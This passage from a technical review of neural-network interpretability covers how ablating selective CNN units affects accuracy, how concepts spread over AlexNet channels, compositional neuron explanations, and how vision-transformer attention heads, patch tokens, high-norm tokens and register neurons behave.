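A unit's selectivity was a poor guide to how much damage removing it would do. In the network trained on digits, the correlation between the two was only 0.095. In the CIFAR-10 network it was −0.428, so removing more selective channels tended to do less damage, but this came mostly from the early layers. In the ImageNet network, removing selective channels did no more damage than removing unselective ones. Morcos and colleagues warned that studying highly selective units, or finding the images that most activate single units,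 "may be misleading".

Their broader reason for this suspicion was that heavy dependence on a few units seemed to be a sign of memorising. Networks trained on shuffled labels, which could only memorise the images, lost accuracy faster as units were removed than networks trained on the correct labels. Of 200 networks trained on the normal CIFAR-10 labels, the five that performed best on new images also withstood ablation better than the five that performed worst.

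They did not test AlexNet, which may behave differently. Their convolutional networks used batch normalisation, which the original AlexNet lacks. When they trained CIFAR-10 networks without batch normalisation, many more channels were highly selective and the networks were more sensitive to ablation.

### Large losses for a few classes

Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2018), in *Revisiting the Importance of Individual Units in CNNs via Ablation*, ran a similar experiment on AlexNet but recorded the change in accuracy for each class. They trained versions on ImageNet and on Places, and most of their figures are for Places.

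Conv5 unit 115 in the Places network responds to beds. Removing it lowered overall accuracy only from 50.6% to 50.4%, but lowered accuracy on youth hostels by 23 percentage points and on bedrooms by 15. Removing a unit that responds to waterfalls lowered accuracy on the waterfall class by 50 points. For more than half of the conv5 channels, removing the channel lowered accuracy on at least one class by over 10 points, although no single removal changed overall accuracy by as much as one point.

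Picking the worst of 365 classes makes any unit look more important, since there will always be some class where the network gets a few more images wrong. This cannot explain the largest effects, because Places has 200 validation images per class, so a drop of 50 percentage points means 100 fewer images classified correctly. Zhou and colleagues also compared the channels with random directions. They rotated conv5's output, set one rotated coordinate to zero and rotated back. This reduced accuracy on the worst-hit class less than removing a real channel did.

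The reported results for AlexNet trained on ImageNet are only examples. Removing a unit that responds to signs on a white background reduced accuracy on ambulances, tow trucks and pop bottles, and removing a wheel unit reduced accuracy on classes of things with wheels. The pattern matches the Places results, but the Places percentages may not apply to ImageNet.

### How both results can hold

Every class in the Places validation set has the same number of images, so the overall loss is the average of the 365 class losses. An overall loss of 0.2 points means a total of about 73 points over all classes. Youth hostels and bedrooms account for 38 of these, about half, but add only 0.1 points to the average. Some other classes gain slightly when a unit is removed, which offsets part of the loss.

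The same arithmetic can make an unselective unit look more important than a selective one. Suppose that, in a network with 1,000 classes, removing a selective unit lowers accuracy by 20 points on each of two classes and leaves the rest unchanged. Overall accuracy falls by 0.04 points. If removing an unselective unit lowers accuracy by 0.1 points on every class, the change is too small to notice in any one class, but overall accuracy falls by 0.1 points, more than twice as much.

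In AlexNet trained on Places, Zhou and colleagues found that removing less selective units tended to cause larger drops in overall accuracy, in line with what Morcos and colleagues had found. Removing more selective units tended to cause a larger drop in accuracy for the worst-hit class. The sum of the absolute values of a unit's weights predicted both kinds of drop.

Gale and colleagues suggested that flaws in the selectivity measure CCMAS might explain why Morcos and colleagues found no special role for selective units. Those flaws are probably not the main explanation, because Zhou and colleagues used the same measure and found a role once they looked at individual classes.

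They also tested whether a unit's properties can predict which class is hurt most by removing it. They trained five copies of the Places network from different starting weights, fitted a simple classifier to the conv5 units of three copies, and tested it on the other two. The classifier named the worst-hit class correctly for 38.1% of the units when given each unit's selectivity for each class, and for 38.7% when given its Network Dissection scores. Uniform guessing among 365 classes would be right about 0.3% of the time. Labels are therefore informative about what a unit does for the network, though the classifier was wrong for most units.

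### Groups of units, and the fully connected layers

Other units can often make up for a missing one, so Zhou and colleagues measured how much a class depends on a group of them. They removed conv5 channels one after another, each time choosing the one whose removal most reduced accuracy on a given class. On average, accuracy fell by about 28% after five channels and by more than 40% after ten. Removing the same number of random channels had a negligible effect. The network therefore uses perhaps a dozen of the layer's 256 channels to recognise a class.

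With dropout, the network relies on more units to recognize each class. When Zhou and colleagues applied dropout to conv5 as well as the fully connected layers, single conv5 channels became much less important to any class, and Network Dissection found far fewer interpretable ones. Overall accuracy was 2% lower. Because AlexNet normally uses dropout in fc6 and fc7 but not in conv5, single units in those two layers may well matter less than single conv5 channels.

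Results from fully connected layers fit this expectation. Kanda, Sasaki and colleagues (2020), in *Deleting object selective units in a fully-connected layer of deep convolutional networks*, deleted single units from AlexNet and one other type of network. Deleting a selective unit slightly improved performance, while deleting unselective ones significantly reduced it. But networks with both kinds of unit did better than networks with only one kind, so the selective units were still useful. Deleting one might have improved performance only because it had too often raised the score of the class it responds to most.

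*Ablation Studies in Artificial Neural Networks* (2019) also found a mixture, with some units mattering for most classes, some for specific classes, and some for none. A unit's incoming weights gave an indication of its importance, as in Zhou and colleagues' experiment.

### Training a network to be less selective

Ablation removes a unit from a network that learned to work with it. It cannot establish whether the network needed to learn selective units in the first place, and if several units do the same job, removing one may have no visible effect. Leavitt and Morcos (2020), in *Selectivity considered harmful*, raised both objections and controlled selectivity during training instead. They minimised

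loss = classification loss − α × mean CCMAS of the hidden channels

A negative α penalises selectivity, and a positive α rewards it.

They trained ResNet18, a residual network, on Tiny ImageNet, a reduced version of ImageNet. With α at zero, mean selectivity was 0.35 and accuracy was 51.6%. With α at −1, selectivity fell to 0.22 and accuracy rose to 53.6%. The gain in accuracy lasted until selectivity fell to 0.12, and accuracy became clearly worse only below about 0.10. Even the smallest reward for selectivity reduced accuracy significantly, and a strong one reduced it to about 25%.

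In other networks, lowering selectivity did not improve accuracy, but even large reductions lowered accuracy only slightly. In ResNet20, trained on CIFAR-10, Leavitt and Morcos could reduce selectivity by a factor of 2.5 with no loss of accuracy, and by a factor of about 20 with a 2% loss. In a network similar to VGG-16, a tenfold reduction lowered accuracy by about 1%.

Penalizing selectivity in single channels might only move it into combinations of channels. Leavitt and Morcos therefore searched each layer for the weighted sum of channels with the highest selectivity. In all but the last two convolutional layers, this maximum also fell as the penalty grew, so most of the selectivity had not simply moved. In those two layers it stayed about the same, perhaps because they are so close to the output, which has to distinguish the classes.

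These experiments are good evidence that a convolutional network can classify well without many class-selective channels, but they don't show that a normally trained AlexNet makes no use of the ones it has. Removing the bed channel from a trained network damages its recognition of bedrooms, even if another network could have learned to recognise bedrooms without such a channel. The experiments also concern selectivity for classes, not for simpler features. Leavitt and Morcos cite work by Ukita in which removing channels strongly selective for one orientation did more damage than removing weakly selective ones.

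Changing the selectivity measure would probably not solve the problem. Lado (2025) ranked face-selective units in deep networks by the effect of removing them and found that a broad range of selectivity measures agreed poorly with that ranking. Researchers still have to remove a unit and check the classes one by one to learn what it contributes.

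## Concepts spread over several AlexNet units

When researchers remove AlexNet's channels one after another, accuracy on a class declines gradually, so several channels seem to represent the class together. This raises the question of how many units are involved in representing a concept, and how many concepts each unit helps to represent.

### How many channels an object class needs

In *Analyzing the Performance of Multilayer Neural Networks for Object Recognition*, Agrawal, Girshick and Malik (2014) tested whether concepts are spread over several units in Caffe's AlexNet. They cut objects from the 20 PASCAL VOC classes out of photographs and recorded the highest activation of each of the 256 conv5 channels on each object.

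An initial search for single channels that could recognise a class found some that came close, but only for a few classes, such as bicycles, people, cars and cats.

They then counted how many channels each class needs. For each class, they trained a linear classifier, which gives every channel a weight, and ranked the channels by the size of their weights. They kept only the top one, two, three, five and so on, trained a new classifier on those, and compared its average precision with that of all 256 channels. (Average precision is high when images of the class rank above all others.)

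| Class | Channels for 50% of full performance | Channels for 90% |
|---|---|---|
| person | 1 | 15 |
| cat | 2 | 20 |
| car | 3 | 30 |
| bicycle | 3 | 35 |
| horse | 10 | 45 |
| bird | 15 | 80 |
| sofa | 25 | 100 |

Across all 20 classes, a median of 40 channels gave 90% of full performance. Some of the 20 channels used for cats may respond to wheels or leaves instead, because a classifier can give a channel a negative weight and count its response as evidence against a cat. Ranking channels by weight also may not find the smallest possible set.

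The median in fc7 was 36 units. When Agrawal and colleagues trained the network further on the PASCAL classes, the fc7 median dropped to about eight, while the conv5 median fell only from 40 to 35. So a class can depend on far fewer units near the output once the network has learned that class as a category.

Which units are active seems to matter more than how active they are. Replacing every positive activation with 1 lowered mean average precision on PASCAL image classification from 74.1% to 73.7% for fc7 and from 65.6% to 60.8% for conv5.

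Agrawal and colleagues also listed the 50 most important conv5 channels for each of 20 classes and compared the lists. The lists overlapped little, although related classes shared more channels. Some overlap is unavoidable because the lists have 1,000 entries in total and the layer has only 256 channels, so a channel appears in about four lists on average.

### Net2Vec

Fong and Vedaldi (2018), in *Net2Vec*, extended this approach to the concepts in Broden, the labelled image collection behind Network Dissection, and to all five convolutional layers of an AlexNet trained on ImageNet. For each concept and layer, they learned a vector w with one weight per channel. To find the pixels that belong to a concept, they computed

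M(x) = σ(Σₖ wₖ · [Aₖ(x) > Tₖ])

Aₖ(x) is channel k's activation map for image x, and Tₖ is the same 0.5% threshold that Network Dissection uses. The bracket is 1 where the channel exceeds its threshold and 0 elsewhere. σ turns the weighted sum into a number between 0 and 1, and a pixel counts as part of the concept if that number is above 0.5, that is, when the sum is positive.

For example, suppose the weights for "dog" are +1 for a fur channel, +2 for a muzzle channel and −2 for a carpet channel. On a dog's back, only the fur channel fires, so the sum is 1 and the pixel counts as dog. The fur channel also fires on a shaggy rug and would mark it as dog by itself, but the carpet channel fires there too, so the sum is −1 and the pixel doesn't count.

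A second version decides whether the concept appears anywhere in the image. It uses each channel's average activation over its map, without a threshold, and adds a learned constant b:

f(x) = σ(b + Σₖ wₖ · mean of Aₖ(x))

Fong and Vedaldi compared the learned weighted combination of channels with the best single channel on images they had not used for training. This matters because, on the training images, a combination can always match a single channel by giving every other channel a weight of zero. The table shows the share of concepts for which the combination did at least as well as the best channel.

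| Task | conv1 | conv2 | conv3 | conv4 | conv5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Marking the concept's pixels | 91.6% | 86.8% | 84.0% | 82.3% | 75.7% |
| Detecting the concept in an image | 87.8% | 90.2% | 85.0% | 87.9% | 88.1% |

The decline in the first row may reflect the difficulty of learning the weights more than a better match between single channels and concepts in later layers. Fong and Vedaldi traced the failures mostly to concepts with fewer than 100 training examples and to objects that cover less than 1% of an image, which are hard to outline on the coarse maps of later layers.

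For some colours, the combination scored up to four times as high as the best channel. The gains were larger in AlexNets trained without human labels, at five to six times, compared with two to four times in networks trained with labels. Network Dissection had found few object detectors in the networks trained without labels, but these networks may still represent objects across more channels.

In conv5, performance at marking a concept's pixels peaked at about 8 channels for parts and materials, 16 for objects and 128 for colours. *Local Concept Embeddings for Analysis of Concept Distributions* (2023) later used 16 channels for one of its comparison methods. These peaks partly reflect the threshold. Each channel fires on only 0.5% of positions, so 8 channels can cover at most 4% of them and 16 at most 8%, which is enough to make a common colour need many channels. Detecting whether an image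 contains a concept involves no threshold, so the gains from combining channels on that task are better evidence that concepts are spread out. Scenes needed about 15 channels for detection, and most other types of concept reached their best performance by 50.

The combination also worked on more ordinary images. For many photographs of dogs, the best single channel marked none of the dog's pixels, often because its activation never reached the threshold. Combining channels with learned weights gave informative outlines for most of the dogs Fong and Vedaldi displayed, including some of the lowest-scoring ones.

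Single channels are still a useful guide to the combinations. For 82% of the concepts in conv5, channels that matched the concept better by themselves also tended to get higher weights in the combination. In conv1, this was true for only 47% of concepts.

The weight vectors closest to the one for "dog" were those for "cat", with a cosine similarity of 0.81, and "horse", with 0.73. Adding the vector for "blue" to the one for "grass" and subtracting the one for "green" gave a vector closest to the one for "sky", but with a similarity of only 0.17.

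All these vectors come from classifiers that Fong and Vedaldi added to the network. The classifiers show that AlexNet's channels contain enough information to find a concept, but not that AlexNet itself combines the channels in the same way.

### One channel, many concepts

Fong and Vedaldi also counted the concepts for which each channel was the best single channel. About 15% of conv1 channels were the best for at least 20 concepts when marking pixels, and at least 30 when classifying images. In most layers, a substantial share of channels were not the best for any concept.

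These counts overstate how much the channels represent. Every concept has a best channel, even if no channel matches it well, and there are far more concepts than conv1 channels. Fong and Vedaldi give an average of 10.7 concepts per conv1 channel for their 682 concepts with outlined pixels, which implies 64 channels. Torchvision's AlexNet has 64 conv1 channels, while the original has 96, so their channel numbers probably apply only to torchvision's version.

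Conv5 channel 66 marked sheep, horses and cows. Fong and Vedaldi suggest that it responds to the torsos of such animals. If so, it detects one visual feature shared by three Broden concepts.

### Describing a unit with a formula

Net2Vec finds a combination of channels that represents a given concept. Mu and Andreas (2020), in *Compositional Explanations of Neurons*, instead searched for a combination of concepts that describes a given unit. They joined Broden's labels with AND, OR and NOT, and scored each formula by its IoU, the overlap between the pixels it covers and the pixels where the unit fires. They matched one unit to the formula "(water OR river) AND NOT blue".

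There are too many formulas to try them all, so the method uses beam search. It scores each concept on its own and keeps the ten best. It then extends each of these with every other concept, keeps the ten best results, and repeats until the formulas reach a set length.

As a small example, suppose there are only three labels and 28 pixels:

| Region | Pixels | Labels | Does the unit fire? |
|---|---|---|---|
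| green lake | 4 | water | yes |
| brown river | 4 | river | yes |
| blue sea | 6 | water, blue | no |
| blue river | 2 | river, blue | no |
| sky | 10 | blue | no |
| field | 2 | none | yes |

The unit fires on 10 pixels, and "water" covers 10 pixels. They share 4 pixels, so the union is 10 + 10 − 4 = 16 and the IoU is 4/16 = 0.25.

| Formula | Pixels covered | Of these, unit fires on | Union | IoU |
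|---|---|---|---|---|
| water | 10 | 4 | 16 | 0.25 |
| river | 6 | 4 | 12 | 0.33 |
| blue | 18 | 0 | 28 | 0 |
| river AND NOT blue | 4 | 4 | 10 | 0.40 |
| water OR river | 16 | 8 | 18 | 0.44 |
| (water OR river) AND NOT blue | 8 | 8 | 10 | 0.80 |

A search that keeps the two best formulas at each step would first keep "river" and "water", then find "water OR river", and then the full formula. "Blue" alone scores zero, but excluding it later improves the formula.

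Mu and Andreas applied the method to the last convolutional layer of a ResNet-18 trained on Places365. The average IoU rose from 0.059 with single concepts to 0.099 with formulas of up to ten concepts. Network Dissection would have labelled unit 106 "bullring", with an IoU of 0.05. The ten-concept formula for this unit had an IoU of 0.17 and included pitches, tennis courts and baseball fields but excluded football fields.

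Mu and Andreas also used the formulas to predict how edited images would fool the network. One unit that contributed to the class "swimming hole" fired for water that wasn't blue. Making the water blue changed the prediction to "grotto", and did so in several other networks. Adding an igloo to a corridor changed the prediction to "clean room", but only in the network they had studied. These edits are a useful check because they change the image instead of just measuring overlap, but they cover only a few chosen examples. *Post-hoc Interpretability for Neural NLP* (2021), a survey of explanation methods for language models, objects that they did not check whether their explanations are grounded in the model.

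### How often beam search misses the best formula

Beam search can discard a formula that would have become the best one after another step. La Rosa and Gilpin (2026), in *Guaranteed Optimal Compositional Explanations for Neurons*, developed a search that is guaranteed to find the best formula. For each partial formula, their algorithm calculates upper and lower limits on the IoU that any extension could reach. It discards a formula only if that formula's upper limit is below the highest lower limit found so far.

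They compared this with beam search on the last convolutional layers of networks trained on Places365, using formulas of up to three Broden concepts. Beam search missed the best formula for 23% of AlexNet's units and 9% of ResNet-18's. For the units where the two methods disagreed, the best formulas had only slightly higher IoU than beam search's, averaging 0.049 rather than 0.046 in AlexNet and 0.077 rather than 0.073 in ResNet-18.

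The descriptions could change much more than the scores, as in these AlexNet units:

| Unit | Formula from beam search | IoU | Best formula | IoU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | (floor AND yellow) OR ballroom | 0.0426 | (yellow OR airport terminal) AND floor | 0.0525 |
| 21 | (road AND street) AND NOT white | 0.0281 | (waiting room OR poolroom) AND floor | 0.0313 |
| 22 | (ceiling AND living room) AND NOT black | 0.0406 | (bedroom OR living room) AND ceiling | 0.0473 |

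The best formula for unit 2 is "(yellow OR airport terminal) AND floor". To find it, the search has to keep "yellow OR airport terminal" after its second step. Beam search drops that shorter formula because it also covers yellow things that aren't floors, so it scores poorly until the third step adds "AND floor".

For unit 21, one formula describes streets and the other describes indoor floors, but their scores differ by only 0.003. Both scores are below Network Dissection's cut-off of 0.04, so neither formula should count as an explanation. La Rosa and Gilpin question whether it is worth searching for the optimal formula for such units.

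Guaranteeing the optimal formula also takes much longer. With Broden's labels, the search took nearly two hours per AlexNet unit on one graphics processor, compared with about two and a half minutes for the paper's fastest beam search. The optimal formula is only the one with the highest IoU among formulas of this length and form. A better description may need a fourth concept or a word that Broden lacks.

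### Longer formulas fit better by construction

A search that allows up to ten concepts can still return a single one, so raising the limit can never lower the best possible IoU. La Rosa, Gilpin and Capobianco (2023), in *Towards a fuller understanding of neurons with Clustered Compositional Explanations*, warn that longer formulas can raise IoU artificially. Mu and Andreas's increase in IoU from 0.059 to 0.099 is therefore not by itself evidence that their units represent combinations of concepts.

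When a formula's IoU is low, adding a loosely related concept can raise it. Suppose a formula has an IoU of 0.05 and the search adds "OR igloo". Each igloo pixel that the formula didn't already cover adds one to the intersection if the unit fires there, and one to the union if it doesn't. The IoU rises if the ratio of pixels where the unit fires to pixels where it doesn't is above 0.05, so the unit needs to fire on only about 5% of the new pixels. That is still ten times the 0.5% expected by chance, so the added concept isn't meaningless.

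With 1,105 concepts and three ways to join them (OR, AND, and AND NOT), there are about 12 billion ways to write a three-concept formula, which makes chance matches more likely. Mu and Andreas chose each formula by its IoU on a set of labelled images and reported that same IoU. Scoring the chosen formulas on separate images, as Fong and Vedaldi did with their weights, would show how much of the gain is due to chance.

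La Rosa and colleagues recommend reporting other measures alongside IoU, including the share of the formula's pixels on which the unit fires and the share of the unit's firing pixels that the formula covers. In the water example, adding "AND NOT blue" raises the first share from 50% to 100% and leaves the second at 80%. The first share would be low for the pixels that "OR igloo" adds, which would reveal the weak match.

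### Three explanations for a mixed unit

A unit described by a formula such as "A OR B OR C" is polysemantic only if A, B and C are unrelated. The unit may instead respond to a broad concept that includes all three, or to a visual property they share but Broden has no label for.

Mu and Andreas inspected 128 of their ResNet-18 units and the ten-concept formulas for them:

| What the unit seemed to respond to | Units |
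|---|---|
| a broad concept with related words, such as towers or bathrooms | 50 |
| a shared visual property with unrelated words | 28 |
| a narrower version of a concept, such as water that isn't blue | 10 |
| at least some unrelated concepts | 40 |

Mu and Andreas concluded that the unit with the formula "cradle OR autobus OR fire escape" detects vertical rails, although the formula makes it look polysemantic because Broden has no label for them. The AlexNet unit that responded to both dog faces and arrays of dots may be a similar case. Conv5 channel 66, which responds to sheep, horses and cows, fits a broad concept better, although a shared texture or body shape could also explain its responses.

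Whether a unit is classified as polysemantic depends on what the person inspecting the images notices. They may overlook a real common property, or find one in almost any three things if they look hard enough. The unit behind the igloo example seems to detect clean rooms and ice, which could count as two concepts or as one, since both are often white and smooth. The share of polysemantic units in this sample, 31%, could therefore be too high or too low.

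New images can help tell the three kinds apart. A unit for sports fields should respond to a type of field that isn't in its formula. A unit for vertical rails should respond to a plain set of bars, and should stop responding to a bus once a researcher edits out its vertical lines. A unit is more likely to be polysemantic if it still responds to clean rooms and igloos after a researcher changes their colour and texture, but doesn't respond to other smooth white things. A better name won't fix the label of a polysemantic unit, so researchers have to use other units as well to separate its concepts, for instance with a sparse autoencoder.

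## Attention heads and tokens in ViTs

In every block of a ViT, attention can connect any two tokens, so researchers have to measure how far information travels in a trained network.

### Attention distance

Dosovitskiy and colleagues used a head's attention weights to calculate how far away it gets its information:

attention distance = Σⱼ aᵢⱼ dᵢⱼ, averaged over patches i and over images

Here aᵢⱼ is the weight that patch i gives to patch j, and dᵢⱼ is the distance between the two patches in pixels. For example, if a patch gives half its weight to itself and a quarter to each of its left and right neighbours, 16 pixels away, its attention distance is 0.5 × 0 + 0.5 × 16 = 8 pixels. A head that spreads its weight evenly over a 224-pixel image has an average distance of just under 120 pixels.

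Dosovitskiy and colleagues found that some heads in the lowest blocks attended to most of the image, while others consistently attended over short distances. Attention distance grew with depth. The local heads were less pronounced in hybrid models, which process the image with a convolutional network before the transformer. This suggests that local heads serve a similar function to early convolutional layers.

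Raghu, Unterthiner and colleagues (2021), in *Do Vision Transformers See Like Convolutional Neural Networks?*, repeated the measurement on 5,000 images, mostly with models trained on JFT, Google's in-house image collection. They found the same mixture of local and global heads in the two lowest blocks, but only global heads in the two highest.

Two heads can have the same attention distance and still behave differently. If a head divides its weight equally between a patch 64 pixels to the left and one 64 pixels to the right, its distance is 64. A head that attends only to the patch on the right also has a distance of 64. *An Image is Worth More Than 16x16 Patches* (2024) therefore reports a second measure, attention offset, which is how far the center of the attended region is from the token. The offset is 0 for the first head and 64 for the second.

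Raghu and colleagues also tested whether local and global heads compute different things. They grouped first-block heads from most local to most global and compared each group's outputs with the lower layers of a ResNet, a convolutional network. They measured similarity with centred kernel alignment (CKA), which is high when two layers treat the same pairs of images as similar. The more global the heads were, the less their outputs resembled the ResNet's. So global heads in the first block do not simply reproduce early convolutional features over a larger area.

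Attention distance describes only what a head adds to a token, and the token also keeps its earlier contents. Raghu and colleagues measured the combined effect by calculating how strongly each pixel affects the token at the centre of the image. In the lower layers, the region influencing this token was larger than in a ResNet, and it became much more global about halfway through the ViT. The token's own patch still had an especially strong influence. This influence was much weaker in the output of the attention layers before the network added that output to the residual stream.

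### Local heads and the amount of training data

When Raghu and colleagues trained the large models ViT-L/16 and ViT-H/14 on ImageNet alone, the heads in the lowest blocks did not learn to attend locally, and the models were much less accurate than the versions trained on JFT.

The smaller ViT-B/32 learned local heads from either dataset, with similar accuracy. Raghu and colleagues concluded that local information early in the network is important for strong performance. The pattern fits that conclusion, but it comes from only three models, and a lack of data could separately cause both the missing local heads and the low accuracy.

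ViT-B/16 has as many blocks and heads as ViT-B/32, so it probably learns local heads from ImageNet too. But it has four times as many patches, so the result for ViT-B/32 may not apply exactly.

### What a patch token holds

Raghu and colleagues measured how much each layer changes a token by dividing the length of the vector that enters the layer by the length of the vector the layer adds to it. A ratio of 10 means the added vector is a tenth as long as the one that enters.

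In a ViT-B/16 trained on ImageNet, the ratio for the class token was high in the first half of the network and low in the second, while the patch tokens had the opposite pattern. The early blocks therefore mostly change the patch tokens, and the later blocks the class token.

Raghu and colleagues then used CKA to compare single tokens in the final block with patches of the input image. Tokens from the interior of the image were most similar to the patch at their own position. Tokens from the edge also resembled other edge patches. The ResNet's final layer had much weaker localisation.

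Part of this difference comes from how the networks classify images. A ResNet averages all positions before classifying, while a standard ViT uses a class token. When Raghu and colleagues trained a ViT to classify from the average of its tokens, its final tokens were much less tied to their positions.

Simple classifiers trained on a single patch token from a standard ViT-B/32, using ten ImageNet images per class, did poorly. In the version trained with averaging, a single token from the last block worked about as well as all of that block's tokens pooled together.

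### Does the last block erase location?

Ghiasi and colleagues agreed that patch tokens keep their spatial information in blocks 1 to 11 of ViT-B/16, but argued that block 12 mixes the tokens until they all hold roughly the same information.

In their first test, Ghiasi and colleagues let the patches attend only to each other in blocks 1 to 11. For block 12, the last block, they inserted a class token computed without any image patches. This token was the same for every image, so it could get information about the image only in that block.

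In their second test, Ghiasi and colleagues left the network unchanged but applied its class head, the final linear layer, to one patch token at a time. They did not retrain this layer, which had been trained only on the class token.

| Test on ViT-B/16 | Top-1 accuracy | Top-5 accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| normal network | 84.20% | 97.16% |
| class token kept apart until block 12 | 78.61% | 94.18% |
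| class head on one patch token, average over positions | 75.75% | 90.99% |
| class head on one patch token, best position | 80.16% | 95.65% |

The first test shows that the network retains most of its accuracy when the class token is kept apart until the last block. The class token may still have a role in earlier blocks, since keeping it apart lowers accuracy by 5.6 percentage points. In Raghu and colleagues' ViT-B/16, the layers also changed the class token substantially throughout the second half of the network.

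The second test is good evidence that information about the whole image reaches the patch tokens. However, a token has 768 coordinates, so it could encode the image's class along some directions and the content of its own patch along others. The class head would use the class directions, while a comparison with the input patches could still detect the patch content. High accuracy from a patch token therefore does not prove that the token has lost its local information. Ghiasi and colleagues have some separate evidence of such a loss. For instance, a last-block neuron that responded to shopping carts had a fairly uniform activation map across the image.

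The two groups' results conflict on how well a single patch token can identify the class. Raghu and colleagues trained their classifiers on only ten images per class, but this does not fully explain the conflict, because classifiers trained in the same way on the class token did well. The models also differed, since Raghu and colleagues used a ViT-B/32 trained on JFT and Ghiasi and colleagues used a ViT-B/16. The ViT-B/16 was probably also trained on a larger dataset than ImageNet, though not necessarily JFT, because it is more accurate than PyTorch's ImageNet-only version, which reaches 81.1%.

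Another reason may be that training does not control what the last block writes into the patch tokens. Schaffer, Manor and Michaeli (2026), in *The Explainability Illusion*, point out that the loss in most ViT classifiers depends only on the final class token. The contents of the final patch tokens are therefore a by-product of weights learned for the class token, and two equally accurate ViTs could easily differ in what those patch tokens contain. Activation maps from blocks 1 to 11 are safer for studying units, because both groups found that tokens in those blocks keep their place in the image.

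### Tokens with abnormally large norms

Even before the last block, some patch tokens lose much of their local content. Darcet, Oquab and colleagues (2023), in *Vision Transformers Need Registers*, noticed bright spots in the attention maps of several ViTs, often on empty background. The tokens at these spots had unusually large norms. (A token's norm is the length of its vector.)

"Vision Transformers Need Registers" studied high-norm tokens mainly in the largest DINOv2 model, which has 40 blocks. Most of the model's patch tokens had a norm below 100, but 2.37% had a norm above 150. The high-norm tokens began to stand out around block 15, and they appeared only after a third of training. They tended to occur where a patch closely resembled its four neighbours, as in a uniform background.

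To find out what these tokens contain, Darcet and colleagues trained linear classifiers on single tokens. The classifiers identified a token's position correctly for 41.7% of ordinary tokens but only 22.8% of high-norm ones. High-norm tokens were also worse for reconstructing the pixels of their patch. For recognising the content of the whole image, they were better:

| Token given to the classifier | ImageNet | Aircraft types | Car models |
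|---|---|---|---|
| class token | 86.0% | 87.3% | 91.5% |
| high-norm patch token | 69.0% | 79.1% | 85.2% |
| ordinary patch token | 65.8% | 17.1% | 10.8% |

Darcet and colleagues proposed that large, well-trained ViTs learn to find redundant patches and reuse their tokens to store information about the whole image. If so, giving the network other places to store this information should make the high-norm patches disappear. They added extra tokens, called registers, that start out the same for every image and that the network discards at the end. In models trained with registers, the registers had the abnormally high norms and the patch tokens no longer did.

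Adding registers barely affects classification. A DeiT-III model, a ViT trained on labels, had an accuracy of 84.7% with and without them. But a method that uses the model's internal features to locate objects improved with registers from 11.7% to 27.1% on one dataset. A ViT's accuracy therefore doesn't show whether some of its patch tokens no longer describe their patches.

### Which ViTs have them

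| Model | What it learns from | Sizes in which Darcet and colleagues found high-norm tokens |
|---|---|---|
| DINO | images without labels | none found |
| DINOv2 | images without labels | Large, Huge and giant |
| OpenCLIP | images with captions | Base and Large |
| DeiT-III | images with class labels | Base and Large |

ViTs trained on ImageNet labels can therefore have these tokens. However, the DeiT-III model that Darcet and colleagues trained themselves used ImageNet-22k, the larger version of the dataset. The finding does not establish that the tokens also occur in Dosovitskiy and colleagues' ViT-B/16 or in PyTorch's version trained on 1,000 classes. Darcet and colleagues could not fully determine which aspects of training produce them.

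Comparisons between models depend on how "high-norm" is defined. *Do All Vision Transformers Need Registers?* (2026) re-examines registers in several architectures and counts the 2% of tokens with the largest norms in each model as outliers. Under this rule, every model has outliers, about four of the 196 patches per image on average, even if their norms are hardly larger than the rest. The important difference between models is whether the distribution has a separate group of very large norms, as it did in DINOv2.

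In a ViT that does have them, a high activation at a background patch may have little to do with that patch. Someone who labels a neuron by cropping its most activating patches could end up with pieces of sky that only mark where the network stored other information.

### Register neurons

In *Vision Transformers Don't Need Trained Registers*, Jiang, Dravid and colleagues (2025) traced the high norms to a few feed-forward neurons. They worked mainly with an OpenCLIP ViT-B/16 and recorded the largest patch norm after every attention and feed-forward layer for 1,000 ImageNet images. The norms jumped after the feed-forward layer of block 6. From then on, the class token also attended strongly to these patches.

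In that layer, fewer than ten neurons had consistently high activations at the patch with the largest norm. These neurons were also active at the other high-norm patches and almost nowhere else. Jiang and colleagues called them register neurons and wrote a simple search for them:

1. Find the high-norm patches in each image.
2. For every neuron in the blocks up to the point where the norms jump, average its activation at those patches over many images.
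3. Keep the ten neurons with the highest averages.

They then tested whether these neurons cause the high norms. For each register neuron, they copied its highest activation to a chosen patch and set its activation to zero everywhere else. The high norm and the class token's attention both moved to that patch. They could also arrange the high-norm patches in the shape of a heart. Changing random neurons in the same way had little effect.

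Jiang and colleagues used the same intervention to remove the abnormal norms from a trained network's image patches. They added one extra token, initially all zeros, and moved the register neurons' activations there. OpenCLIP's accuracy on ImageNet stayed at 71.3%, but it fell by about 20% when they instead set the register neurons to zero everywhere. The network therefore needs the high activations somewhere, but they do not have to be on an image patch.

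Register neurons are difficult to explain with concept-based methods. They often activate most strongly on plain backgrounds, so a method that inspects the top patches might label them "sky" or "wall". That label would fit many of the patches but miss what the neurons do. Moving the activations revealed the neurons' function because it changed the network's computation.

Jiang and colleagues reported similar results for a DINOv2 model. They did not test a ViT trained only to predict ImageNet classes, so it is unknown whether such a ViT has register neurons and, if so, whether it has as few.

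### Turning tokens and weights into class scores

A ViT's class head offers another way to inspect its internal vectors. The head normally converts the final class token z into 1,000 scores:

scores = W · LN(z) + b

W has one row of 768 weights for each class, LN is the final layer normalisation, and b holds one constant per class. Every token in every block also has 768 coordinates, so one can apply this formula to any of them. Applying it to all the patch tokens in a block gives a map of scores for each class, such as a 14 × 14 map for "elephant". Researchers hope the scores are high on the elephant and low elsewhere.

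The technique comes from language models, where it is called the logit lens. *Analyzing Vision Transformers for Image Classification in Class Embedding Space* (Vilas, Schaumlöffel and Roig, 2023) extended it to ViT classifiers. A language model is trained to make a prediction from each of its final-layer tokens, whereas a ViT's head is usually trained on only the class token.

One can decode feed-forward weights in a similar way. Each feed-forward neuron has an output vector v of 768 weights. When its activation is a, it adds a · v to the token. Multiplying W by v gives 1,000 numbers, one for each class score that the neuron could raise or lower. If the number for goldfinches is 0.3 and the neuron's activation is 2, its direct contribution to the goldfinch score is 0.6, ignoring layer normalisation's rescaling.

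This calculation is most accurate for a neuron acting on the class token in the last block, because only the class head follows. Later layers may change the contribution of a neuron in an earlier block. A neuron acting on a patch token affects the classification only if attention carries its output to the class token, and attention multiplies that output by further weights.

### Aligned, inverted and unrelated maps

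Schaffer and colleagues tested whether maps decoded from patch tokens mark the object. For each image in PartImageNet++, a dataset with outlined objects, they calculated the correct class's score at every patch and compared the average on the object with the average on the background. They called a model aligned if the object scored higher in at least two thirds of the images, inverted if it scored higher in less than one third, and unexplainable if the share was in between.

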